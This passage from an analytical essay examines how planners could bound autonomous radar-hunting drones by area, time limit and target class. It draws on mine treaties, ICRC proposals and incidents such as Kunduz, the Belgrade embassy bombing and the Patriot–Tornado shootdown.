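The no-strike list is different from the restricted target list, which covers lawful targets that commanders have put limits on for other reasons. An enemy radar might be restricted because intelligence staff learn more from listening to it than they would gain by destroying it. A crew could check with headquarters before attacking, but a drone out of contact cannot, and it may be unable to tell that radar from others of the same model. The planner would therefore have to exclude the ground around the radar, and the exclusion fails if the radar moves.

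Crews can lose contact as well. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. The crew had taken off early without the no-strike information, and their satellite radio failed on the way, so they could not receive it in flight. CENTCOM, the American command for the region, says aircraft systems now carry the no-strike database from take-off to reduce reliance on communications after launch. Planners would also have to load the database onto the drone before launch, and its copy would not include anything people add to the list later.

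### Static and dynamic boundaries

A static boundary stays fixed for the whole mission, while a dynamic one can change during the flight. The main argument for a static boundary is that commanders and lawyers can examine the exact line before launch. Neighbouring units also know where it will be, and investigators can tell afterwards which line applied.

The case for a dynamic boundary is that in a fast advance, ground commanders may frequently shift the line beyond which aircraft can attack with less coordination. Under the American manual, the operations staff announce the new line and when it takes effect, then confirm with liaison staff that everyone has received the change. They cannot confirm that a drone out of contact has received it.

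Suppose the battalion south of the rectangle advances 3 km past the southern edge, 20 minutes after the drone loses its link. Headquarters could warn a crewed aircraft by radio, but the drone would still be using the old 2 km strip, with friendly troops up to 1 km inside the area where it may attack. The battalion would have to wait for the timeout before advancing that far or accept the danger, so a static boundary on the drone also restricts friendly forces.

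Planners can get some of the benefit of a moving boundary by arranging the changes beforehand. The manual provides for "on-order" lines that staff distribute before they are needed, and for "on-call" restrictive fire areas with dimensions, locations and restrictions fixed in advance. Both normally take effect when someone orders them. For the drone, the planner could set a time instead, so that the southern strip widens from 2 km to 5 km after 20 minutes. The drone needs only its clock to make the change, and lawyers can review both versions of the strip before launch. But the battalion then has to keep to the schedule, because if it advances ten minutes early, the change comes too late.

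The drone could also create boundaries from what it detects. Vagal and colleagues describe dynamic fences that a civilian drone generates in flight, such as a sphere around another drone. The radar-hunting drone might detect a convoy and draw a 500 m no-engagement zone around it. This needs no radio link, but it works only if the sensors recognise the convoy.

Changes that the drone's software makes to the engagement area after launch are easiest to accept if they can only shrink it. Like software that can only cancel strikes, they then allow nothing beyond what people assessed before launch. Software that can also expand the area could lead to strikes in places nobody reviewed, so planners might let the drone shrink the area but require a fixed outer boundary.

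### How large the area can be

To defend the choice of area, the planner first needs to know who is in it. Suppose a team of analysts can check 20 km² of recent imagery an hour for people, protected sites and radars that look like the target. The full 200 km² rectangle would take them ten hours, and some of their information would be old by the end. If they have only five hours, the planner should either find more analysts or cut the area to 100 km².

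Terrain affects how much the analysts can see. They might quickly confirm that open desert is empty but be unable to tell whether people are living under a forest canopy, so 20 km² of forest could be harder to justify than 100 km² of desert. Terrain can also mark the area's edge. The American manual recommends placing no-fire areas on identifiable terrain where possible. A drone can use coordinates instead, but soldiers can see which side of a river they are on without consulting a map.

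Boundaries with neighbouring units also limit the area. Under the manual, units normally don't fire across a boundary unless they have coordinated the strike with the neighbour or are firing beyond an agreed line. A commander may sometimes fire across without coordination at a positively identified enemy, but should then use direct or observed fire. Nobody observes the drone's strikes, so the planner shouldn't rely on this exception. Before launch, the planner should get the agreement of every unit whose ground the engagement area extends into.

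The target's mobility is a reason to draw a larger area, because the target may escape from a small one. A mobile radar that can drive at 30 km/h can cover 22.5 km in 45 minutes, more than the length of the rectangle. An area certain to contain a radar last seen at its centre would be a circle of about 1,590 km², eight times the size of the rectangle. The planner could not justify that area just by pointing out that the radar might be anywhere in it, because the drone might strike in a part that nobody has assessed.

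The area can sometimes be made smaller by considering where the target can go. A heavy radar vehicle might be confined to roads and firm ground. If the rectangle has 40 km of suitable road, a strip extending 500 m on either side covers roughly 40 km², less than a third of the 132 km² engagement area. The analysts can check an area that size in two hours. But civilians use the same roads, so the smaller area could easily contain most of the people in the rectangle.

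### Errors in drawing the area

Accidentally swapping two digits of a latitude, so that 34.56 degrees becomes 34.65, moves a point by about 10 km, the full width of the rectangle. Altitudes can be wrong even if the number is right. A ceiling of 1,000 m might be measured from sea level or from the ground. Over a plateau 700 m high, a drone that measures from the ground could climb to 1,700 m above sea level, into airspace that the planner thought was left clear for other aircraft. Satellite navigation adds a third reference, a mathematical model of the Earth's surface that can differ from sea level by up to about 100 m.

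Other errors come from the map itself. In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav military procurement agency. According to CIA testimony, intelligence officers had the headquarters' street address but needed coordinates, so they consulted two commercial maps from 1989 and 1996 and an American government map from 1997. None of the maps identified the headquarters or showed the embassy's new location.

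The planners chose the wrong building. A check against protected sites might still have caught the mistake, since all the embassies in Belgrade were on a no-strike list, according to an American military news report hosted on DVIDS. But the Chinese embassy had moved in 1996. The 1997 map still showed it at its old address and an unidentified building at the new one, an official said in a briefing recorded in USINFO's *Transcript*. The intelligence databases did not show the move either.

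A drone could have obeyed its geofence in this situation and still hit the embassy, because the keep-out zone would have been around the old site. The radar-hunting drone searches for its target instead of flying to fixed coordinates, so it avoids the planners' first mistake. It is more exposed to the second because it could strike anywhere in 132 km², including a protected site whose recorded location is wrong.

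The 2015 instruction contains some safeguards against this. Planners must locate protected sites as accurately as targets, and whenever a no-strike or target list changes, they must compare it with the others. They can also add an unverified site to the no-strike list if it might be at risk. Imagery for estimating civilian harm should normally be no more than 90 days old, though a commander can extend this to 180 days if there is no sign of change. The 90-day limit may be adequate for finding a hospital, but imagery that old would not show a camp that people put up last week.

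A building's use can also change. On 28 February 2026 a strike hit a school in Minab, Iran, on a site that had once been part of a naval base. The New York Times (2026) found that the school had been fenced off from the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. A preliminary American investigation found that the United States was responsible and had used outdated target data, according to people briefed on it. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that in October the Pentagon was planning to withhold its report until after the midterm elections. The danger for the drone's planner is treating a whole base as open to attack because most of it is military. Under the instruction, each protected site inside a base should have its own entry.

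Finally, zones can contradict each other. One planner might mark the town as closed to strikes while another marks an industrial district inside it as open. If the software applies zones in the order it loads them, the last one overrides the others, so the result could depend on how somebody sorted a file. A safer rule, which gives the same result in any order, is that a prohibition always overrides a permission and anything outside every permitted zone is forbidden.

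Even with that rule, planners need to look at the combined map. If two villages are 900 m apart and each has a 500 m margin, the margins overlap and close the road between them to strikes. If the margins also apply to flight, they could cut the drone off from part of the rectangle it was supposed to search.

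## Setting the time limit

A time limit caps the delay between a person's decision to use force and the drone's strike. Boulanin and colleagues point out that autonomy puts more time, as well as more physical distance, between that decision and its consequences. Even if a planner marks every hospital correctly on the map, the situation can change before the drone strikes.

The facts behind the decision can go out of date. A family may drive into the rectangle, friendly troops may capture the radar, or a ceasefire may begin. Suppose the drone loses contact at 11:20, and ten minutes later the two sides agree to stop fighting at noon. With a 45-minute timeout, the drone could still attack until 12:05. For the last five minutes, its operators would know that a strike would break the ceasefire, but they could not contact the drone to stop it.

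The ICRC notes that an object stops being a military objective once destroying it no longer offers a definite military advantage. A military radar, for example, would stop being a lawful target once friendly troops had captured it. The ICRC expects such changes to become more likely and larger as the operation gets longer and the area gets bigger.

A longer mission also increases the area the analysts have to check, even if the fence stays where it is. A car travelling at 60 km/h covers 10 km in 10 minutes and 45 km in 45 minutes. To be sure that no car could enter the rectangle during the mission, the analysts would have to check everything within that distance of it, which is about 1,100 km² for a 10-minute mission and about 9,300 km² for a 45-minute one. Roads bend, so the real figures would be smaller. In practice nobody can check 9,300 km², so the planner has to accept some chance that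 somebody arrives.

### When the clock starts

A 45-minute limit is of little use until someone decides when it starts. Suppose the latest imagery of the rectangle dates from 09:30 and the drone takes off at 10:00. The operators expect to lose contact when the drone crosses the fence at 10:20, but jamming cuts the link at 10:10.

| Clock starts at | Time | 45 minutes end at | What the limit controls |
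|---|---|---|---|
| Last confirmed intelligence | 09:30 | 10:15 | The age of the information behind the decision |
| Launch | 10:00 | 10:45 | The total time since the drone left |
| Last human contact | 10:10 | 10:55 | The time during which nobody can call the drone back |
| Entry into the area | 10:20 | 11:05 | The time the drone has to search |

A clock that starts at launch is easy for neighbouring units to plan around, but delays on the way shorten the search. The drone needs 20 minutes to fly 48 km to the rectangle in still air, and almost 27 minutes against a 10 m/s headwind. Starting the clock when the drone enters the rectangle avoids this but creates a worse problem. If the drone spends an hour flying around a storm, it still gets its full 45 minutes, but the imagery is by then an hour older than planned.

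The time of last contact matters most for Norway's objection that people must be able to reassess an attack when circumstances change. The planner should count as contact only a message from a person who has rechecked the situation. If any automatic signal restarted the clock, a weak link could keep postponing the deadline without anyone having looked at the rectangle again.

The 45-minute limit on intelligence expires before the drone arrives, so the planner would need fresher imagery or a longer limit, perhaps 90 minutes. Each clock guards against a different risk, so the drone can run several and stop at the earliest deadline. With limits of 45 minutes from last contact, 45 from entry and 90 from the imagery, the deadlines are 10:55, 11:05 and 11:00 respectively. The drone stops at 10:55, which gives it 35 minutes to search. The planner knows the imagery deadline before take-off, so neighbouring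 units can count on strikes ending by 11:00 whatever happens to the link. The American directive calls for a timeframe consistent with the commander's intentions, which leaves all these choices open.

### How quickly the risk grows

Suppose that civilian vehicles the drone could mistake for air-defence radars enter the rectangle at an average of 0.2 an hour, or one every five hours. Divide the mission into many short slices, each with the same tiny chance of an arrival. The chance of getting through all of them without one approaches e^(−0.2T), where T is the length of the mission in hours. The chance that at least one vehicle arrives is therefore:

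1 − e^(−0.2T)

This comes to about 3% in 10 minutes, 14% in 45 minutes, 45% in three hours and 83% in nine hours, which is the endurance of a Harpy.

These are the chances that a vehicle arrives. For a strike, the drone must also detect the vehicle and mistake it for a radar. If that would happen with one in ten arriving vehicles, the chance of at least one such mistake in 45 minutes is about 1.5%. However, the 14% assumes that the rectangle held no such vehicles when the 45 minutes began. If the last check was the 09:30 imagery and the drone stops at 10:55, the relevant period is 85 minutes and the chance of an arrival rises to 25%, though some of those vehicles might have left again.

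A planner can also choose an acceptable risk and derive the time limit from it. Keeping the chance of an arrival below 5% allows about 15 minutes, and keeping it below 1% allows only 3, which is too short for the drone to fly the length of the rectangle once. A planner who requires 1% needs an emptier area or a drone that is better at telling vehicles apart.

The formula assumes that vehicles arrive independently and at a constant average rate. A weekly market violates the second assumption. An average of 0.2 an hour is about 34 vehicles a week. If 30 of them come during a five-hour market, the chance of an arrival in 45 minutes is about 99% during the market and under 2% for the rest of the week. The 14% figure is then wrong at every hour of the week, and the difference between market hours and other times supports the American delegate's point in Geneva about changing the time of an attack.

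In an evacuation, vehicles arrive together. If they came in groups of ten at the same average rate, a group would arrive once every 50 hours, and the chance of one arriving in 45 minutes would be 1.5%. But if one did arrive, the drone would face ten vehicles full of people. The fighting that the mission supports may also cause people to flee, so a rate measured on a quiet day could be useless on the day of the attack.

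The rate is hard to measure. If analysts watched the rectangle for ten hours and saw two such vehicles, their best estimate would be 0.2 an hour, but a standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.02 to 0.72. Over a 45-minute mission, that range implies a chance of an arrival between 2% and 42%. The formula is therefore more useful for comparing timeouts than for certifying that a particular one is safe.

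### Fuel as a time limit

The time limit should depend on how long the information about the area stays good, which has nothing to do with how long the drone's fuel lasts. If planners based the limit on fuel, a more efficient engine would give the drone permission to attack for longer without anyone having reassessed the area. The drawbacks of a shorter limit are that planners have to justify the number they choose, some drones may return with fuel left and their weapons unused, and some radars will escape.

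The danger to civilians also grows faster than the length of the mission. If vehicles that enter the rectangle stay there, the average total time they spend in it while the drone may attack is 0.2T²/2 hours for a mission of T hours. That is about 3.4 minutes for a 45-minute mission and 13.5 minutes for a 90-minute one, so doubling the mission's length quadruples the exposure. Two 45-minute flights, with a fresh check between them and the second delayed until the area was clear, would bring the total to less than 7 minutes. The second flight would require more fuel, staff time and perhaps another drone.

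### Time limits on mines

*Hague Convention VIII relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907) banned unanchored contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour after the person who laid them stopped controlling them. For a drone, the nearest equivalent is a clock that starts at the last human contact. The convention limited anchored mines by position, requiring them to become harmless as soon as they broke loose from their moorings. A drone that loses permission to strike when it leaves its permitted area follows the same principle.

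The convention left large gaps. It set no fixed deadline for making mines harmless if they stayed on their moorings. Belligerents only promised "to do their utmost" to do so "within a limited time". States that did not yet own suitable mines only had to convert their stocks as soon as possible. The rules applied only if every belligerent was a party. A later article on the treaty, *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, concludes that partly for this reason it has never strictly applied in any war, although it has influenced customary law. The convention also leaves out modern influence mines, which can detonate without a ship touching them.

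The Strait of Hormuz is a recent example of mines outlasting the situation in which they were laid. Just Security's *Mined and Blockaded*, written in April 2026, cited the one-hour rule in its case against Iran, whose forces had reportedly laid mines from small boats without mapping them and let some drift. In late June the International Maritime Organization still estimated that about 80 mines were in the shipping lanes, according to Bloomberg's *IMO Estimates There Are 80 Mines in Hormuz’s Shipping Lanes* (2026). American forces began preparing to clear them on 11 April and announced in late August that the lanes were clear, according to Schuler's *U.S. Military Says It Has Cleared Iran’s Mines From Strait of Hormuz* (2026). But the American commander gave no count of the mines and declared only the two main routes clear, as Kazianis noted in *The US Navy Says the Hormuz Mine Routes Are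 Now Clear* (2026).

*Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996) set numerical standards for land mines. It distinguishes a self-destruction mechanism, which destroys the mine, from a self-neutralisation mechanism, which makes it inoperable but leaves it in place. A mine self-deactivates when a part it needs, such as a battery, runs out for good.

Aircraft and artillery can scatter anti-personnel mines over ground that nobody watches. Under the protocol, at least 90% of these mines must self-destruct within 30 days, and each must have a self-deactivation mechanism as a back-up. After 120 days, no more than one in 1,000 may still work as a mine. If 10% fail to self-destruct and the two mechanisms fail independently, the back-up can fail in no more than 1% of cases.

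The same standards cover anti-personnel mines that soldiers lay by hand, unless they put them in a marked and fenced area that troops monitor. Mines that spray fragments in one direction are also exempt for up to 72 hours without marking or fencing, provided that the unit that laid them is right beside them and troops keep civilians out. The protocol therefore requires a timer mainly where nobody is supervising the weapon, as is the case with a drone out of contact.

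Anti-vehicle mines are a closer precedent than anti-personnel mines for a drone that hunts radars, but the rule for them is much weaker. Scattered anti-vehicle mines need an effective self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism only "to the extent feasible", and the rule sets no failure rate or number of days. Their back-up must disable them when they no longer serve their military purpose. The ICRC uses this wording for autonomous weapons that people cannot switch off, but omits the feasibility condition. Engineers would have to argue about when a purpose had ended, so a drone treaty could instead copy the numbers in the anti-personnel rule. For example, it could allow no more than one drone in 1,000 to be capable of a strike one minute after its timeout, which engineers could test.

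States could postpone applying the standards to existing anti-personnel mines for up to nine years, and Belarus cited this clause in 2004, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. Most states did not think the standards went far enough, and in 1997 they banned all anti-personnel mines, including those with timers.

### How the timers worked in the field

American forces used about 118,000 self-destructing mines in the 1991 Gulf War, with timers set to 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days. *Military Operations* (2002), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, compared the Department of Defense's claim that self-destruction was 99.99% reliable with what a clearance company found afterwards. The claimed rate implies about 12 failures, but the company reported 1,977 in just one of the seven sectors of the Kuwaiti battlefield.

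That would be a failure rate of 1.7% even if every American mine had landed in that one sector. According to the army's own field manual, 2 to 5% of mines fail to self-destruct as intended, which would mean roughly 2,400 to 5,900 failures across the whole war. The company's count fits the manual far better than it fits the official figure.

The Department of Defense (2004) objected that GAO had confused landmines with other unexploded ordnance and so implied too high a failure rate. The company did report 746 failed mines of an artillery-fired type of which American forces said they had fired only 432. But excluding all 746 still leaves 1,231 failed mines, about a hundred times the expected number. The department's best evidence was proving-ground tests in which almost 67,000 mines left no live ones behind. Conditions in Kuwait were harsher, and field manuals warned that these mines become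 less reliable on sand and hard surfaces.

A mine that fails to self-destruct may no longer work as a mine. In one test of 564 mines, 66 failed in some way, but GAO lists only one that could still explode, along with 24 that had never armed. There is less evidence on battery back-ups. Clearance workers said that mines they thought were American exploded for no apparent reason more than a year after the war, long after the batteries should have died. They suspected that the desert heat was the cause.

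These failure rates do not carry over directly to drones, because a mine's timer has to set off an explosion after hours or days outdoors, while a drone's timer only has to block a strike less than an hour after take-off. The mines' safety margins are more useful. American mines start destroying themselves after 80% of the set time, so a four-hour mine may go off after 3 hours and 12 minutes. Disposal teams wait 22 days before approaching a 15-day mine. A planner could similarly promise neighbouring units that strikes will end at 11:00 and program the drone to stop at 10:55.

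### After the deadline

Self-destruction can itself be dangerous. In March 2026, images from a village near Shiraz in Iran appeared to show American BLU-91/B anti-tank mines, according to CBS News' *U.S. appears to drop anti-tank mines*. Four munitions experts also identified the devices as BLU-91/Bs for a Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). US Central Command declined to comment. Iranian state media reported several deaths and said that some of the devices had exploded after people handled them. Richard Weir of Human Rights Watch told CBS News that the timer adds a danger, because a mine can go off beside someone who doesn't know it is there.

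A drone has more options because it can keep flying after its permission to attack ends. If it reaches its deadline in a far corner of the rectangle, it may be 69 km from home, a flight of 29 minutes. With 20 minutes to reach the rectangle and up to 45 minutes of searching, it needs fuel for more than an hour and a half. A planner who lets it attack until the tank is nearly empty can no longer choose where it comes down.

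The planner also has to allow for weapons already on their way. If friendly troops will enter the rectangle at 11:00 and a missile takes 25 seconds to reach its target, the last launch has to come before 10:59:35.

The drone could stop engaging and keep circling, which would let it resume if contact returned and a person renewed its permission. While circling, it would be an armed aircraft in airspace that other users may expect to be empty. If it leaves, it carries a live warhead over people along the route, and friendly air defences may shoot at it because it doesn't answer the radio. To return, it needs a reserved corridor and a return time that the air-defence crews know.

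Landing away from base avoids a long return flight but puts the drone within reach of enemy soldiers, who may recover its software, and of civilians, who may pick up its warhead. Self-neutralisation makes the warhead safer for whoever finds it, but it does not remove the explosive, and the finder cannot tell whether it worked. If the drone blows itself up in the air, it leaves less to find, but the fragments land on whatever is below.

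A sensible plan would combine these. At the deadline, the software must block all further attacks without waiting for any other step, and the drone then flies home. If it can't get there, it heads for a ditching site that people checked before launch and permanently disables its warhead on the way. A fuse that cannot fire once its battery is flat is a back-up if the rest fails. It makes sense to leave permanent disabling until last, because a drone that destroys its own fuse at 10:55 is of no use if its operators regain contact at 10:56.

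### Clock faults

Ordinary clock drift hardly matters over 45 minutes, because a cheap quartz clock that is wrong by 20 parts per million gains or loses only about a twentieth of a second. Restarts are far more dangerous. If the software crashes after 40 minutes and begins counting again from zero, the drone could attack for a total of 85 minutes. The drone should therefore keep saving the elapsed time to memory that survives a loss of power.

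People can also enter the wrong time. Suppose a planner in a country three hours ahead of Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) types in 11:05 local time, and the software reads it as 11:05 UTC, which moves the deadline to 14:05 local time. The drone then has 3 hours and 45 minutes from its entry at 10:20, and the chance that a civilian vehicle arrives rises from 14% to 53%. A maximum duration stored separately would catch this mistake.

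Satellite navigation supplies accurate time as well as position, but an enemy who can fake the signal might make the drone's clock run behind. A simple on-board counter avoids this because it needs no outside signal. The drone could use both and stop attacking when either reaches the deadline or when they disagree by more than a few seconds. An enemy could then end the mission early by interfering with the satellite signal but could not extend it.

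## Defining what the drone may engage

Even with a well-drawn boundary and a working clock, the drone still has to tell radars from everything else in the rectangle. People often use the word "target" for three different things:

- The legal category is what the operators mean the drone to attack, here enemy air-defence radars that are lawful targets at the moment of the strike.
- The target profile is the sensor pattern that stands for that category on board.
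- The triggering object is whatever produces the pattern in front of the sensors. It may be an enemy radar, but it could also be a friendly radar of the same model, a civilian weather radar with a similar signal, or a decoy.

If the target profile is too broad, a civilian object such as a weather radar fits it, and the drone attacks that object with every component working properly. Even if the profile is tight, haze or a faulty sensor may make a grain lorry appear to fit. Better sensors would help with the lorry but not with the weather radar, which really does fit the profile. No profile can fully match the legal definition of a target, because a radar whose crew surrendered ten minutes ago may look and sound the same as before.

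Choosing a class also lets the drone choose individual targets. A United Nations transcript records an understanding that the chair stated on this point on the last day of the September 2026 talks. He distinguished a group of targets that military personnel have themselves identified, such as a particular formation, from a class within which the system determines which objects to engage. A weapon that works from a class still counts as autonomous. If analysts find four radar vehicles parked together and send a drone to attack those four, people have chosen the group, whereas "any air-defence radar in the rectangle" is a class.

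### The Tornado and the Patriot battery

In March 2003 an American Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. An RAF board of inquiry investigated, and the Ministry of Defence published its findings in 2004.

The battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when the Tornado appeared on their screen with the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The software had classified the aircraft by its flight path. The criteria covered the many anti-radiation missiles in use around the world, and the Tornado met them as it began descending towards its base. The board considered the criteria far too broad and thought they should have reflected the threat from Iraq.

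The legal category was enemy missiles, and the profile used to identify them was a range of flight paths. The software applied its criteria correctly, but the object that triggered it was an aircraft coming in to land.

The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence. They had sent a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft's equipment should answer automatically, but got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed without warning its pilot. The battery had not loaded one of the two sets of codes it could have used. Much of its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the fuller picture of air traffic that other units had. Their training had concentrated on recognising generic threats, with little on spotting false alarms.

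The board's recommendations included reviewing the Patriot's classification criteria, rules for opening fire, crew training and identification procedures, and addressing the risk that a Tornado's identification equipment could fail unnoticed. The joint ICRC and SIPRI study of 2020 attributed the Patriot incidents to long periods of boredom among supervisors, but in this case the board's findings point more towards a broad target profile and a crew with few ways to check it.

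The drone out of contact has no crew to check anything, but it usually has more time. The board concluded that if the Patriot crew had held their fire, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A radar on the ground is not flying towards the drone, so planners can require several consistent detections before an attack. (They may have to accept a risk to the drone while it looks again, since the radar could be guiding missiles at it.)

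### Targets whose legal status stays the same

Under Additional Protocol I, an object can become a military objective through its nature, location, purpose or use. A tank qualifies by nature. The ICRC's examples of the other three are a hill (location), a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross (purpose) and a hotel temporarily housing troops (use). In every case, destroying the object must also offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

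The ICRC would limit autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military objectives by nature, because a judgment made at activation can hold only if the object's legal status is unlikely to change before the strike.

A civilian lorry that the army has requisitioned to carry soldiers to the front is a military objective while it does so. If it drops off the soldiers and goes back to carrying vegetables, it becomes a civilian object again, although its shape, heat and engine noise have barely changed. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) makes the same point about a bus that returns to civilian use before the weapon strikes. An enemy submarine, by contrast, will still be a warship 45 minutes later.

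A submarine is easier to identify as a military target than a lorry. The ICRC thinks that a weapon set to a particular submarine's sonar signature, shape and direction of travel is unlikely to attack a merchant ship. But a weapon set to attack utility lorries that soldiers have taken over could easily hit similar lorries full of fleeing civilians. This could happen even if the weapon recognised lorries perfectly, because the difference lies in who is inside and why.

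Judging an object by its purpose is harder still, because it depends on what the enemy intends to do. A person might infer from intercepted orders that a column will cross a certain bridge at noon, but a drone can't detect that plan by observing the bridge. Additional Protocol I also gives reason for caution, since it presumes in cases of doubt that an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a house or a school, is not contributing to military action.

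Air-defence radars are military by nature, so the restriction would not limit the hypothetical mission. It would not make the mission safe either. The restriction keeps the legal category stable, but somebody still has to write a target profile that fits it. Armies build some ambulances on the same chassis as their armoured personnel carriers, so a profile based on the carrier's shape could match a legally protected vehicle. The Patriot's software made its error while searching for enemy missiles, which are plainly military.

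### Weapons that target people

The ICRC wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. As worded in its working paper, the ban would cover any autonomous weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" and any whose target profile represents a person. The quoted wording closely follows the 1997 treaty's definition of anti-personnel mines.

The ICRC's proposal concerns what triggers the weapon, and people may still die in a strike that it permits. For example, the drone could attack an air-defence radar vehicle even though destroying it would probably kill the crew. It could not target the crew as they fled the vehicle.

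A person's legal status can change much faster than a vehicle's. The ICRC notes that a soldier can go from lawful target to protected person within seconds by surrendering or by being too badly wounded to fight. States have not agreed on a single gesture that legally signals surrender. Some, including Canada and the United States, treat a white flag as a request to talk, while others, including France and Belgium, treat it as surrender. A soldier putting down a rifle to surrender may also produce much the same sensor readings as one lifting it to fire. For civilians, protection can depend on motive, which a camera cannot detect. A civilian who steals weapons from a base to sell them remains protected, but one who steals them to help the enemy can lose protection while doing so.

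An autonomous weapon may pick out a wounded soldier half an hour after anyone last looked. Artillery crews don't see their victims surrender, but they fire at a place and time that a person has chosen, often with an observer watching, and can stop when the observer reports white flags. The ICRC adds that weapons unable to recognise surrender or wounds could, if used in swarms, leave no survivors, which might breach the ban on fighting on the basis that there will be none.

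The working paper also warns that police forces or criminals might acquire such weapons. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, has called for a similar ban on weapons that target people "whether by design or in practice" (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). The words "in practice" would matter for a drone whose target profile describes a small vehicle but which often attacks people on motorcycles.

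The ICRC says its proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people reflects present practice, since armies now use autonomous weapons against objects. It thinks the ban would work best if states agreed to it before anyone developed weapons for use against people. A disputed episode in Libya suggests that it may already be late for that. In 2021 a panel of experts reporting to the UN Security Council wrote that drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems" such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish loitering munition, had hunted down convoys and fighters as forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar retreated in 2020. The panel said the autonomous systems could attack without a data connection to their operators.

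The panel's account doesn't establish that an autonomous weapon hunted people, although many news reports treated this as the first such case. The panel grouped the Kargu-2 with remotely piloted drones and other loitering munitions, and it used the phrase "remotely engaged", which suggests that people were controlling at least some of the strikes. It described what the weapons' programming allowed, but did not identify a strike in which a Kargu-2 chose its own target, or anyone killed in such a strike. The manufacturer's chief executive later said the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button.

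His company had an obvious interest in saying so, and it had advertised the drone's autonomous functions. Still, the evidence supports only the claim that a weapon with some autonomous capability was present in the fighting. Wreckage alone would seldom show whether the drone selected its own target, because a munition steered by an operator can leave the same crater. Investigators would need the drone's records or the operators' testimony.

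### The states that reject the restriction

The draft of December 2025 restricted targets to "military objects". This was looser than the ICRC's wording, because the phrase has no settled legal meaning and might include a lorry that happens to be carrying troops. The restriction was gone by the summer of 2026. The ICRC asked for its own wording instead, and said the removal and the lack of a ban on targeting people "significantly undermine" the text.

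The delegations that resisted, including Israel and China, mostly objected to fixed lists of measures in general. According to the United Nations transcript, Israel also considered existing IHL sufficient for any weapon with autonomous functions. The United States proposed measures that direct a weapon's effects against "military objectives", including by adjusting the types of targets it can engage. This wording would permit all four kinds of military objective, so a hotel full of troops could qualify as a target.

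At a preparatory meeting the following week, Russia went further and argued that these weapons offer large advantages that could reduce harm under IHL, according to another United Nations transcript. Türkiye had accepted the final report on the understanding that it created no new legal obligations, and opposed using the group's work as the basis for a binding treaty.

These positions have a reasonable argument behind them. IHL lets armies attack objects that are military only because of how they are used, and many armed groups own few purpose-built military vehicles. If one side moves its rockets in ordinary lorries, a strict rule would put those lorries off limits to the other side's autonomous weapons. A commander might also have excellent evidence that every lorry on a desert track in the next ten minutes will carry rockets. The ICRC calls its proposals "additional and complementary to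 existing IHL", so states that refuse them can fairly say they are refusing a new rule.

Under the rule, an army could still attack those lorries with any weapon that a person aims at a particular target. It would lose only the option of having a machine pick them out unsupervised, which is when mistakes about lorries are most likely. The desert commander's evidence is strong only for a short period and a small area. A treaty could make an exception for such cases, but states would then argue about which lorries it covered.

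The ICRC did not get the treaty negotiations it wanted. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Review Conference in November ended with an agreement to keep talking until 2028, after Russia blocked formal negotiations. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also reports no firm commitment to rules. For now, each state decides whether to accept the restriction.

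### How often an alarm is right

The ICRC considers an attack indiscriminate if the user activates the weapon without knowing whether other objects could trigger strikes, and which ones. For any target class, even a clearly military one, planners therefore need to know what else fits the profile and roughly how much of it is in the area.

Suppose the rectangle contains 5 enemy radars and 500 other vehicles. When the drone examines a radar, there is a 95% chance that it raises an alarm, meaning that it treats the object as a match. When it examines any other vehicle, the chance is 1%. On average, it will raise:

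- 5 × 0.95 = 4.75 correct alarms
- 500 × 0.01 = 5 false alarms

About half of the drone's alarms are wrong, because there are a hundred ordinary vehicles for every radar and the drone mistakes 1% of those vehicles for radars. This surprises many people, who expect a 1% false-alarm rate to mean that 1% of alarms are false.

With only 50 other vehicles, the drone would raise 0.5 false alarms on average, and about 90% of its alarms would be right. Neither the drone nor the permitted class has changed. In general, for R radars, V other vehicles, a detection rate d and a false-alarm rate f, the share of alarms that are right is approximately:

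dR / (dR + fV)

Planners cannot calculate this from the drone's specifications alone, because R and V are properties of the place where it flies. A limit on target class therefore depends on the limit on area, and a drone that is acceptable over one valley may be unacceptable over the next.

Shrinking the search area does not always raise the share of alarms that are correct. If the radars and the other vehicles are spread evenly, halving the rectangle halves both, so the number of mistakes falls but the share of correct alarms stays the same. Planners raise the share by removing ground where ordinary vehicles gather and radars are unlikely to be. If 450 of the 500 vehicles are in the town, the keep-out zone around it raises the share from 49% to 90%. Narrowing the search to a strip along the roads could lower the share, since it might remove the empty fields and leave most of the traffic.

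Even if 90% of alarms are right, that may not be good enough. If the drone attacks whenever it raises an alarm, a 1% false-alarm rate per vehicle gives a chance of about 39% (1 − 0.99^50) of at least one false alarm among 50 other vehicles. For 99% of alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate must fall to about one vehicle in 1,000 with 50 other vehicles present, and about one in 10,000 with 500. Demonstrating rates that low takes a great many trials.

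The calculation also assumes that the radars are there. If they drove away overnight, every alarm is false, and with 500 other vehicles in the rectangle, the drone still has a more than 99% chance of finding something to attack. Good intelligence about the enemy therefore protects civilians too, by helping to keep drones from searching areas without targets.

Looking again before attacking helps less than it seems to, because a vehicle that resembles a radar on the first look will probably still resemble one on the third. If the false alarm rate were 1% per look and errors were independent, the chance of the drone mistaking a vehicle for a radar on three separate looks would be one in a million. An average rate of 1% could mean that every vehicle has a small chance of confusing the drone, in which case repeated looks would eliminate many errors. It could also mean that five milk tankers of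 one model confuse the drone every time, in which case looking again would eliminate none.

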